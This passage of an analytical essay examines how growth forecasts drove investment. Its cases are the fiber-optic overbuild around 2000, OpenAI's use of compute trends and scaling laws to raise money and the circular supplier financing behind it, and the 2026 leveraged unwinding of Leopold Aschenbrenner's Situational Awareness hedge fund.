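Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because the correction had been in print since 1998 and several consulting firms had also published slower growth rates. Odlyzko (2008) notes in *Technology manias* that WorldCom spoke of tenfold annual growth while Global Crossing, which also built long-distance networks, spoke of twofold growth. The two figures could hardly both be right, yet the contradiction did not discourage investors.

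### What the money built

Companies laid 100 million miles of fiber around the world in the two years to mid-2001 and spent $35 billion on these networks, according to the Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* estimates that the miles of fiber in US long-distance networks grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period, equipment that sends many colors of light down one strand raised each fiber's capacity a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold.

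Demand grew so little because the Internet was still a small part of it. At the end of 1997, the Internet used about 10 percent of long-distance bandwidth. Telephone calls used 45 percent and were growing by 10 percent a year, and private corporate networks used the other 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent a year. If those rates held for four years and Internet traffic doubled annually, the total would be 0.45 × 1.46 + 0.45 × 3.84 + 0.10 × 16, or about 4 times the original. If Internet traffic had doubled every 100 days instead, the total would have been nearly 2,500 times the original. Even a 500-fold expansion would then have left a shortage, so Crowe's conclusion followed from the premise.

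The timing suggests that the claim encouraged companies to lay fiber. By Galbi's figures, long-distance companies had 3.4 million miles of fiber in 1997 and 3.7 million in 1998, so most of the fivefold growth came after the claim was already famous. But *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (The Seattle Times, 2002) also blames easy money and deregulation, and *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002) cites analysts who thought the real problem was that new carriers had put growth ahead of everything else. Global Crossing's bankruptcy supports their view, because the company had claimed only that traffic doubled each year.

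The claim could influence network construction because investors who believed it supplied the money, but it had far less influence on how much data people sent. The nearest thing to an experiment is the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998, traffic grew faster for a short while and then returned to its usual pace. Capacity rose almost fivefold during the second half of 2000, again without major new growth in traffic. Between May 1996 and February 2001, capacity grew by 165 percent a year and traffic by 88 percent. This was a single academic link, but Odlyzko and Coffman found traffic roughly doubling each year at many other institutions.

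In the feedback equation, b was well above zero for fiber and close to zero for traffic. The forecast of how much fiber would be built was self-fulfilling, but the forecast of how much it would be used was not. UUNET's growth figures hid this difference because they measured capacity, and the company could meet a capacity target by spending enough.

Dreazen, citing the research firm TeleGeography, reported that only 2.7 percent of the fiber installed in the United States was in use by 2002. That figure somewhat overstates the waste, because digging is expensive and extra strands are cheap, so companies normally lay more than they need. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65 percent a year for two years, to about an eighth of their starting level. Many companies had run out of money before they could connect their cables to customers, and The Seattle Times found unused fiber ending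 yards from the buildings it was meant to serve. Most long-haul carriers filed for bankruptcy, including 360networks, XO Communications and Global Crossing. WorldCom, which had also misstated its accounts by billions of dollars, collapsed too. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost more than 95 percent of their value.

### What became of the spare fiber

Defenders of the boom reply that the fiber remained. New owners bought networks for a fraction of what they had cost, so they could charge low prices and still make a profit. In an extreme case, 360networks' transatlantic cable cost $850 million to build and sold for $18 million, according to University of Minnesota slides (2005). Cheap long-distance capacity helped make later services such as online video affordable.

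This is a fair defense of the fiber but a weaker defense of the spending. Odlyzko estimates that the US telecom bubble absorbed about $150 billion of real investment, and that about $100 billion of it, spent on long-haul fiber, was wasted apart from some indirect benefits. Home users were waiting mainly for faster local connections, which more cable between cities did not provide. Building early also had a technical drawback. New transmission equipment works best on newer types of fiber, so companies that waited for demand could have laid less fiber of a better type.

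Later traffic also fell short of the forecast. Doubling every 100 days would have multiplied traffic about 2,000 times in three years. According to the annual totals in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), Internet traffic took fourteen years to grow that much, first passing 2,000 times its 1998 level in 2012. Even the yearly doubling that Odlyzko and Coffman had proposed as a kind of Moore's law for data would have meant a 16,000-fold increase by then. Growth has slowed further since, and *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) puts it at 23 percent in 2023 and 17 percent in 2024, measured at the exchange points where networks hand traffic to one another.

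## OpenAI and scaling laws as a case for raising money

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has asked investors to believe that a model trained with far more compute than any before it would be worth the cost. Nobody could test this in advance, whereas investors in fiber could have tested the claim about Internet traffic with simple arithmetic. OpenAI has often used compute curves to make its case, but its founders decided they needed the money before they had published any of these curves.

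OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Many of the founders' emails became public after one of them, Elon Musk, sued the company in 2024. In a 2017 update to Musk, the research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that researchers could now combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, so a laboratory needed a computer cluster at least 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive. By OpenAI's account, the founders tried that year to calculate how much compute human-level AI would take, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, much more than they could raise as a nonprofit. They agreed to set up a for-profit company but not on who would control it, and Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote to his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would be too little, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately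 or forget it".

### The 2018 chart

In May 2018 the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and compute*. They estimated how much compute had gone into well-known AI systems and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Their chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, started with an image-recognition program trained on two graphics chips in less than a week and ended with a program that taught itself to play Go using 300,000 times as much compute. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

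When they could, Amodei and Hernandez counted the arithmetic operations needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes through the data. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and usually assumed that the chips had performed a third of the operations they were capable of. For AlexNet the two methods differed by only 7 percent. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, accurate enough to measure a 300,000-fold rise.

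They attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Cost would eventually limit this, they wrote, but the largest runs still used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. They thought the trend could continue for several more years with enough economic incentive. Their advice was for policymakers, not investors, and it was to prepare for misuse and safety problems. But investors could see from the chart that keeping up with the largest runs was becoming about ten times more expensive every year, before accounting for falling chip prices.

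Within two months, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth astoundingly fast and argued that its cost meant it could last at most 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy changed drastically. As a rough calculation, if the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million in 2018 and computing power grew tenfold a year, the hardware would cost $5 trillion by 2024 at constant chip prices. Even if chips halved in price every two years, it would cost over $600 billion, more than half of the world's annual hardware budget.

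### Microsoft's first billion

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, saying it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. The new arm capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would pay some of this money back to Microsoft for computing.

An email made public in the US government's antitrust case against Google shows some of Microsoft's motives. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Bill Gates and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, that he was very worried about Google's lead. He wrote that Microsoft was years behind in the scale of its machine learning and lacked the infrastructure to copy Google's latest language model quickly. Scott shared OpenAI's belief in scale, but he based it on what Google had already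 built.

OpenAI's scaling-law paper appeared six months after Microsoft invested its first billion dollars, so the paper's publication can't have caused the investment. The founders' emails and the creation of the for-profit arm also came before the paper. OpenAI may still have shown Microsoft early results, and researchers at Baidu had published similar curves in 2017.

### What the scaling-law paper added

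In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured their prediction error, or loss. When they divided compute efficiently between larger models and longer training, the loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Halving the loss would therefore take 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. At one doubling every 3.4 months, that would take less than six years.

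The paper helped reduce one risk for investors, the risk that a training run ten times larger than any before it would produce a model that was no better. With a scaling law, engineers can train small models, extend the curve and predict the large model's loss before spending most of the money. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4, then its best model, from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the curve must flatten eventually, and they did not estimate what a lower loss would be worth to customers.

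### What became of the 3.4-month doubling

The trend in the 2018 chart had already ended by the time OpenAI used the new paper. Its GPT-3 model, published in May 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train. (One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second.) AlphaGo Zero had taken roughly 1,700 in 2017, by OpenAI's figures. Compute had therefore roughly doubled in 31 months, while the trend would have meant a rise of about 550-fold.

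Growth later recovered, but not to its old rate. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, doubling about every five months. OpenAI's total stock of compute was growing only about 2.2-fold a year. Laboratories could expand their training runs faster than their stock of compute for another year or two by devoting a larger share of that stock to training.

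Epoch AI expected even this growth to slow, because large projects take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A data center takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the wait. If OpenAI's growth continued at the same rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with these delays it would take until about 2035.

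Epoch AI also expected investors to pay for growth in steps, checking the returns from each before funding the next. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief, so there was a limit to how much money a forecast could attract. But longer projects make it harder to proceed in steps, because investors may have to decide on the next project before the last one has earned anything, and then they have to rely more on forecasts.

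### From ChatGPT to Stargate

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it gained a million users in five days. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new multiyear investment, which news organizations reported to be $10 billion. By then OpenAI could show investors a scaling law, a series of models that had improved as predicted, and a popular product. OpenAI would probably have found it much harder to raise the money with the scaling law alone, since Microsoft had known about it for three years.

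Two years later OpenAI was asking for much more money. On January 21, 2025, President Trump hosted the White House launch of Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Musk, by then a competitor, replied online that they did not have the money.

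OpenAI's revenue was too small to pay for Stargate. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives the company's annualized revenue for 2024 as $6 billion. (Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve.) Stargate's planned spending averaged $125 billion a year, about 20 times as much, so the partners would have to raise most of the money from people who expected OpenAI to become far larger.

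### The argument of "Three Observations"

Altman's short essay *Three Observations* (February 2025) gives a reason to expect that growth. It makes three claims about the economics of AI and concludes from them that OpenAI sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

The first claim is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If intelligence means the negative logarithm of the loss, this nearly restates the 2020 power law, under which that quantity rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute.

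Performance on a practical task need not rise so evenly. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, looked at how often AI-written programs passed their tests. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate from about 65 percent to 75 percent. The rate was projected to reach only about 80 percent at $1 billion and 90 percent at $1 trillion. The gain from each tenfold increase in spending thus shrank from ten percentage points to five, and then to an average of about three. These projections cover only the gains from more resources, and CSET added that the best results already beat them because people had found better ways to use existing models.

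Altman's second claim is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that lower prices lead to much more use. As evidence, he says the price per token, the small unit of text OpenAI charges for, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But at launch, OpenAI's list price per million input tokens was $30 for GPT-4 and $5 for GPT-4o, a sixfold fall. A 150-fold fall fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and less capable model. Altman also contrasts the trend with Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months, a rate Moore said was not his.

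Prices have fallen fast, but this does not necessarily help investors. If a price falls to a tenth, customers have to buy more than ten times as much before revenue rises. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, expects them to. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), she cites the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption because new uses become worthwhile. This happened with computer chips. But a laboratory that spends billions to reach a new level of capability can charge a high price for it only until competitors offer the same thing for much less.

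The third claim is that the social and economic value of a linear rise in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". The conclusion about investment depends on this claim. Suppose, as in the first claim, that each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence.

| If one more unit of intelligence multiplies value by | Then ten times the spending brings | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
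| 3 | 3 times the value | Falls by 70 percent |
| 10 | 10 times the value | Stays the same |
| 30 | 30 times the value | Triples |

The scaling law is the same in all three rows, so an investor can't use it to determine which row describes the world. Value grows exponentially with intelligence in every row, including the first, where each further round of spending is a worse investment than the last. If each unit of intelligence multiplies value by m, then value is proportional to resources raised to the power log₁₀ m, and it keeps up with spending only when m is at least 10. "Super-exponential" means that m rises as models improve. If m rises without limit, it must eventually pass 10, after which exponential investment would pay off for as long as the pattern held.

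Altman gives no measurement of m. He describes software agents that work like junior engineers and asks readers to imagine a million of them in every field. That may be a good reason to expect great value, but it is a forecast of AI's future abilities and earnings, and the 2020 paper measured neither.

Value to society also differs from revenue for investors. Altman writes that AI may turn out to be like the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people rarely think about transistor companies. This would be good for the public, but it would give anyone lending money against OpenAI's future profits reason to worry.

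### From $500 billion to $1.4 trillion and back

OpenAI signed contracts for computing capacity throughout 2025, and in November Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company gave investors a lower target in February 2026 and had raised it by July. The highest of the later figures comes from a private presentation described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

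| Date | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion | Stargate's data centers, over four years |
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | OpenAI's commitments, over eight years |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Compute, to 2030 |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | Compute, to 2030 |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

The February target was less than half the November commitments, partly because it covered fewer years. The annual average fell from $175 billion to about $120 billion. The figure in the July presentation averages $171 billion a year, almost as much as the November commitments. As Stan cautions, though, it may include spending that the February target left out.

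In the same presentation OpenAI forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, compared with about $36 billion in 2026, which would require growth of 77 percent a year. From 2026 to 2030, it expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in. That shortfall was smaller than the one it had predicted in May, even though its compute forecast had risen, because partners were financing much of the construction.

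Much of the computing capacity OpenAI has ordered does not exist yet. Bao and Zhang (2026), of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, report that OpenAI has contracted for 6 gigawatts of data centers from Oracle, most still in development. In 2025, OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute. It has also agreed to spend $138 billion with Amazon over eight years, and $250 billion with Microsoft.

### When the supplier is also the investor

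Some of the companies that sell compute to OpenAI have also invested in it. In September 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. This is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. According to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), the plan became a $30 billion share purchase in early 2026.

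In a hypothetical case, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which adds $25 billion from other investors and buys $35 billion of chips. The chipmaker's shareholders may take the full $35 billion of reported sales as evidence that customers want its chips, even though $10 billion of it was the chipmaker's own money. If the share price rises as a result, the chipmaker can more easily afford to invest again.

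In October 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia's competitor AMD announced a deal in which OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI would get this right in portions, depending on how many chips it had deployed and on AMD's share price. The last portion required a price of $600, at which all the shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD's shares rose by nearly a quarter on the day of the announcement. An order from OpenAI could therefore raise the value of the shares it stood to receive, and OpenAI could sell those shares to help pay for the order.

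By mid-2026 Nvidia was also discussing guaranteeing loans for a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, was planning for OpenAI. The campus would cost more than $500 billion, including chips. OpenAI had no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders would rely on Nvidia's. A loan's interest rate normally reflects how likely lenders think the borrower is to repay. With Nvidia's guarantee, the rate would be a much weaker sign of whether lenders believed OpenAI's revenue forecast.

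Nvidia's shareholders reacted badly to the first proposal, for a $250 billion guarantee. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* that Nvidia's shares fell 5 percent after the news, and that within three weeks the proposed guarantee had shrunk to less than $120 billion. A separate arrangement to finance OpenAI's chip purchases could still reach $350 billion.

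All this makes it easy to overcount the evidence for AI demand. Nvidia's sales, the $638 billion of work that Oracle's customers have ordered, and banks' willingness to lend for data centers all depend partly on OpenAI's plans, so they aren't independent evidence for its forecast. If OpenAI's revenue falls short, all three could weaken together. Fiber companies overcounted in a similar way when they took their competitors' construction as proof of demand.

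Circular financing can serve real demand, since the chips exist and people use them. Manufacturers have long lent customers money to buy their products, and this can be a sensible way to share the risk of a new market. The useful question is how much of the spending customers outside the circle will eventually cover. In 2025 they covered less than half of OpenAI's costs, which TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* implies were about $34 billion.

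### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responds that it keeps gaining customers as fast as it can add compute. Friar's January 2026 post compares the company's compute with its annualized revenue, and Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* presents the post as a response to critics.

| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
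| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

The number of people using ChatGPT each week rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025. Friar describes a cycle in which compute improves models, better models attract customers, and their payments buy more compute. She argues that OpenAI would have grown even faster with more compute. She also says the company commits money in stages as demand appears and signs flexible contracts.

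This is much better evidence than the fiber companies had. UUNET could meet a capacity target just by spending money, but OpenAI can't make people subscribe. The steady ratio would be surprising if most of its compute were idle.

The figures are weaker evidence that compute caused the revenue. A company that expects more customers will order more compute, so the two would rise together even if the customers came for other reasons. The figures also give little support to Altman's third claim. Revenue grew about in proportion to compute, as in the middle row of the earlier table, where value per dollar stays the same. That could happen because serving twice as many customers takes twice as many chips, with no change in what better models are worth.

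### A change of belief in October 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Six months later it was seeking at least $30 billion more, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, to fund it until it could go public. In *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, Dina (2026) gave the company's annualized revenue as nearly $70 billion, a figure widely circulated at the time.

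A week later, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was actually about $50 billion. Bao (2026) explains that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies in its revenue, while OpenAI does not. Investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to compare the two companies, and the adjusted figure had spread without that explanation.

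OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was 77 percent higher than a year earlier, the rate it needs to sustain until 2030. The correction did not alter what customers had paid, but investors changed their views, and Nvidia's shares fell about 3 percent that day, Oracle's more than 5 percent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, more than 7 percent. These companies' plans depend on investors' confidence in future demand, and OpenAI's revenue was one of the few numbers available for judging that demand.

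OpenAI had to lower its valuation to $1.25 trillion and its fundraising target to about $20 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reports that some investors reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. Besides the revenue correction, Alphabet's shares had dropped 12 percent in one day after disappointing results. By November 12 OpenAI had raised $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Its commitments for chips and data centers had already passed $665 billion in July, according to a figure cited by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

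## The Situational Awareness essay and the fund built on it

OpenAI used compute forecasts to raise money for its own data centers, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher the company fired in April 2024, used one to choose shares. In *Situational Awareness*, published that June, Aschenbrenner (2024) extrapolated the growth of AI compute to 2030 and estimated its cost. He argued that the trend would soon lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He also started a hedge fund to bet on the companies that would supply the chips, electricity and data centers.

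### A trillion-dollar cluster by 2030

The compute used to train the largest models had been growing roughly threefold a year. Aschenbrenner started with the cluster of chips that trained GPT-4 and assumed this growth would continue. He guessed that the world's total AI investment would grow more slowly, doubling each year. The table counts chips in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

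| Year | Chips in the largest cluster | Cost of that cluster | Its power | World AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts | Not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

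The 2030 cluster alone would need more than a fifth of US electricity production, and all the world's AI would need about as much as the United States produces.

Aschenbrenner called these figures back-of-the-envelope, and "over $1 trillion" could mean much more than $1 trillion. His figures for the 2022 cluster work out to $50 billion per gigawatt, and *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* gives the same cost for new data centers in 2025. At that price, 100 gigawatts would cost $5 trillion.

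Aschenbrenner expected companies to pay because each tenfold increase in investment had so far brought in enough revenue to justify the next. OpenAI's revenue had doubled in six months, and he thought it would reach $10 billion a year by late 2024 or early 2025. If the trend continued, he thought an established technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. OpenAI reached $10 billion somewhat later than he expected and was at about $50 billion a year in October 2026. He described the boom as led by investment, which would outpace revenue as long as investors kept seeing returns on the previous round.

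He also thought the trend could be held back if suppliers didn't believe in it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, expected its AI business to grow by 50 percent a year, which he considered far too slow. He wrote that the biggest obstacle to making enough chips might be TSMC "not even trying".

To support his totals, Aschenbrenner cited AMD's prediction of a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027 and Altman's reported effort to raise $7 trillion. Both sources had an interest in large figures, since AMD sells the chips and Altman wanted the money. Aschenbrenner also pointed out that telecom companies had invested nearly $1 trillion, in today's dollars, between 1996 and 2001. The telecom boom shows that an industry can raise such sums, but many of its investors lost heavily when it collapsed.

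### What companies have spent so far

Spending has kept up with the essay's forecast. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* puts the AI industry's capital spending for 2025 at more than $300 billion, over twice Aschenbrenner's estimate of $150 billion for 2024.

Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totaled about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, from October 2026, lists their 2026 plans as about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, about 80 percent more than in 2025.

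These totals include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, while Aschenbrenner was counting AI investment worldwide. But if just over two-thirds of the $740 billion goes to AI, these four companies alone will reach his figure for 2026.

The later years are much harder to match. To get from $740 billion in 2026 to $8 trillion in 2030, spending would have to grow by about 81 percent a year. Aschenbrenner's path adds up to nearly $16 trillion from 2025 to 2030. The consultancy McKinsey has three scenarios for spending on AI data centers over that period, ranging from $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion. The highest is about what Aschenbrenner expected for 2030 alone.

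Aschenbrenner was right that electricity would become a bottleneck, but he underestimated the delays. He wrote that companies could build large gas power plants in about two years. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the wait for the largest gas turbines had reached six years by May 2026.

### From essay to fund

Aschenbrenner ended his chapter on data centers by leaving the implications for Nvidia's and TSMC's shares "as an exercise for the reader", hinting that they were still far too cheap. By June 23, 2024, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) had described him as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. His fund, also called Situational Awareness, began trading that summer. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. They and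 others invested roughly $225 million, according to Stanciuc's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (2026).

*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the fund gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025 and had more than $1.5 billion by October. Its holdings that summer included the chipmakers Intel and Broadcom, the power company Vistra, and Core Scientific, a former Bitcoin miner with data centers to rent out. In early 2026 its largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, according to Fortune (2026). It also owned shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing, and in memory makers such as Sandisk and Micron.

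The fund also sold software companies short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The Free Press explains that Aschenbrenner expected AI to destroy much of these companies' business. The fund gained 439 percent in the first half of 2026.

Outsiders learned about the holdings mainly from Form 13F, a quarterly list that large investment managers must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The form leaves out short positions and counts each option at the full value of the shares it covers. Suppose a fund pays $30 million for options to buy $300 million of one company's shares, and $20 million for options to sell $200 million of another's. Its filing will show $500 million, even though the fund has spent only $50 million and will profit if the second company's shares fall.

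A 13F total is therefore not the amount of money a fund manages, and changes in it do not measure the fund's returns. Insider Monkey's *From Fired Researcher to $13.7 Billion King* appears to have taken its headline figure from a 13F total. *Nicht schon wieder* (Klotter, November 2026) reported that the fund had lost 92 percent of its value that year. That figure was apparently the fall in the fund's 13F total, and investors who had been in the fund since January had made substantial gains.

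Reports disagreed about the fund's size. On July 30, 2026, *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) described it as a $24 billion fund. A day later, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) said its assets had peaked at $45 billion that month. Borrowed money may explain some of the difference.

### How buying shares can help build data centers

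When a fund buys CoreWeave shares on the stock market, the money goes to the seller, not to CoreWeave. The purchase can still help CoreWeave if it raises the share price, because a higher price makes new capital cheaper.

Suppose a company with 100 million shares needs $1 billion for a data center. If its shares trade at $50, it has to issue 20 million new shares, and the existing owners keep 83 percent of the company. At $100, it has to issue only 10 million, and they keep 91 percent. Some boards would reject the first plan and approve the second. A high share price can also reassure lenders, but it contributes little to construction unless the company uses it to raise money.

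A fund can also finance a company directly by buying newly issued shares, whether the company is private or listed. *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader*, by bitfinance, reports that Situational Awareness was an anchor investor in the $27 billion US listing of the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix on July 10, 2026. An anchor investor commits to buying shares before a sale opens. Any money the fund paid for new shares could go toward SK Hynix's factories.

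The fund was small next to the industry's budgets. In October 2025 its $1.5 billion was about 0.4 percent of what the four large technology companies spent that year. Its reported peak of $45 billion was about 6 percent of their planned spending for 2026, and much of that was in existing shares. Those four companies also have large revenues and don't need a hedge fund's approval to build. Smaller companies depend much more on investors. At the end of September 2026 the fund owned more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing.

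The fund may have had more effect through the people who copied it. Son notes that Aschenbrenner's followers searched its quarterly filings for shares to buy. In January 2025, AI shares fell after DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited funding, released a strong model. Goldman reports that a major technology fund held off selling after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." If that account is right, Aschenbrenner's opinion kept money he did not manage in AI shares.

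### July 2026

Chip shares had their worst month since 2002 in July 2026, as traders worried that companies were spending heavily on AI without clear returns. Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, the fund's largest disclosed holdings in March, each fell by more than 35 percent in July, while the software shares it had bet against rose. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of the fund's own. That ratio probably applies only to the fund's listed shares, because a fund that borrows three dollars for each of its own loses everything when its holdings fall by 25 percent.

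A fund that borrows to buy shares has to keep its own money at or above an agreed fraction of the shares' value. If it falls below that, the lender makes a margin call, and the fund must add cash or sell shares. Suppose a hypothetical fund has $10 billion of its own money and $20 billion of borrowed money, its lenders require at least 25 percent, and each $1 billion of shares it sells lowers their price by 1 percent.

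| Step | Shares held ($ billion) | Debt ($ billion) | Fund's own money ($ billion) | Own money as share of holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 33% |
| Prices fall 15 percent | 25.5 | 20.0 | 5.5 | 22% |
| Fund sells $3.5 billion of shares | 22.0 | 16.5 | 5.5 | 25% |
| The sale lowers prices 3.5 percent | 21.2 | 16.5 | 4.7 | 22% |
| Fund sells another $2.3 billion | 18.9 | 14.2 | 4.7 | 25% |

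The second sale lowers prices again, so the fund has to sell a third time. Each sale is smaller than the last, and together they total about $8.4 billion. By then the original 15 percent fall in prices has grown to 22 percent, and the fund has lost 61 percent of its money. It would have lost 45 percent if its own sales hadn't lowered prices.

The outcome depends heavily on how easily the fund can find buyers for its shares. If each $1 billion of sales lowered prices by 2 percent, feedback would be above 1 instead of below it, and the second sale would be larger than the first. The selling would eventually die out as the fund ran short of shares, but by then prices would be down about 40 percent and the fund would have lost nearly 90 percent.

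Roytburg reports that rival traders also worked out what Situational Awareness owned and sold those shares short, betting that the fund would have to sell. Their short selling helped make that forecast come true. In a letter quoted by Sen and Saini (2026), Aschenbrenner told investors that the episode was like a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". The comparison with Merton's bank is fair, except that Merton's depositors were only trying to save their money, while these traders hoped to profit from the collapse.

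On Wednesday, July 29, Aschenbrenner tried to raise cash by selling stakes in private companies, including $3.5 billion of the fund's holding in Anthropic, but the deal fell through. Before the market opened on Thursday, Ken Griffin's investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares for over 10 percent less than their market value. Aschenbrenner repaid the lenders and was left with about $10 billion, including the Anthropic stake.

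The shares then rallied. *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) attributes the rally to a forced seller having left the market. That is fairly direct evidence that one fund's position was affecting the share prices of AI companies. But a few days of forced selling don't show how far the fund had pushed prices up over the previous two years, and it is those higher prices that would have helped companies raise money. Other investors were affected too. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that the trading firm lost about that amount in July, partly on its own investment in the fund. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC had subpoenaed banks for information about the fund's trading, but noted that such an inquiry can end without action.

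### After the collapse

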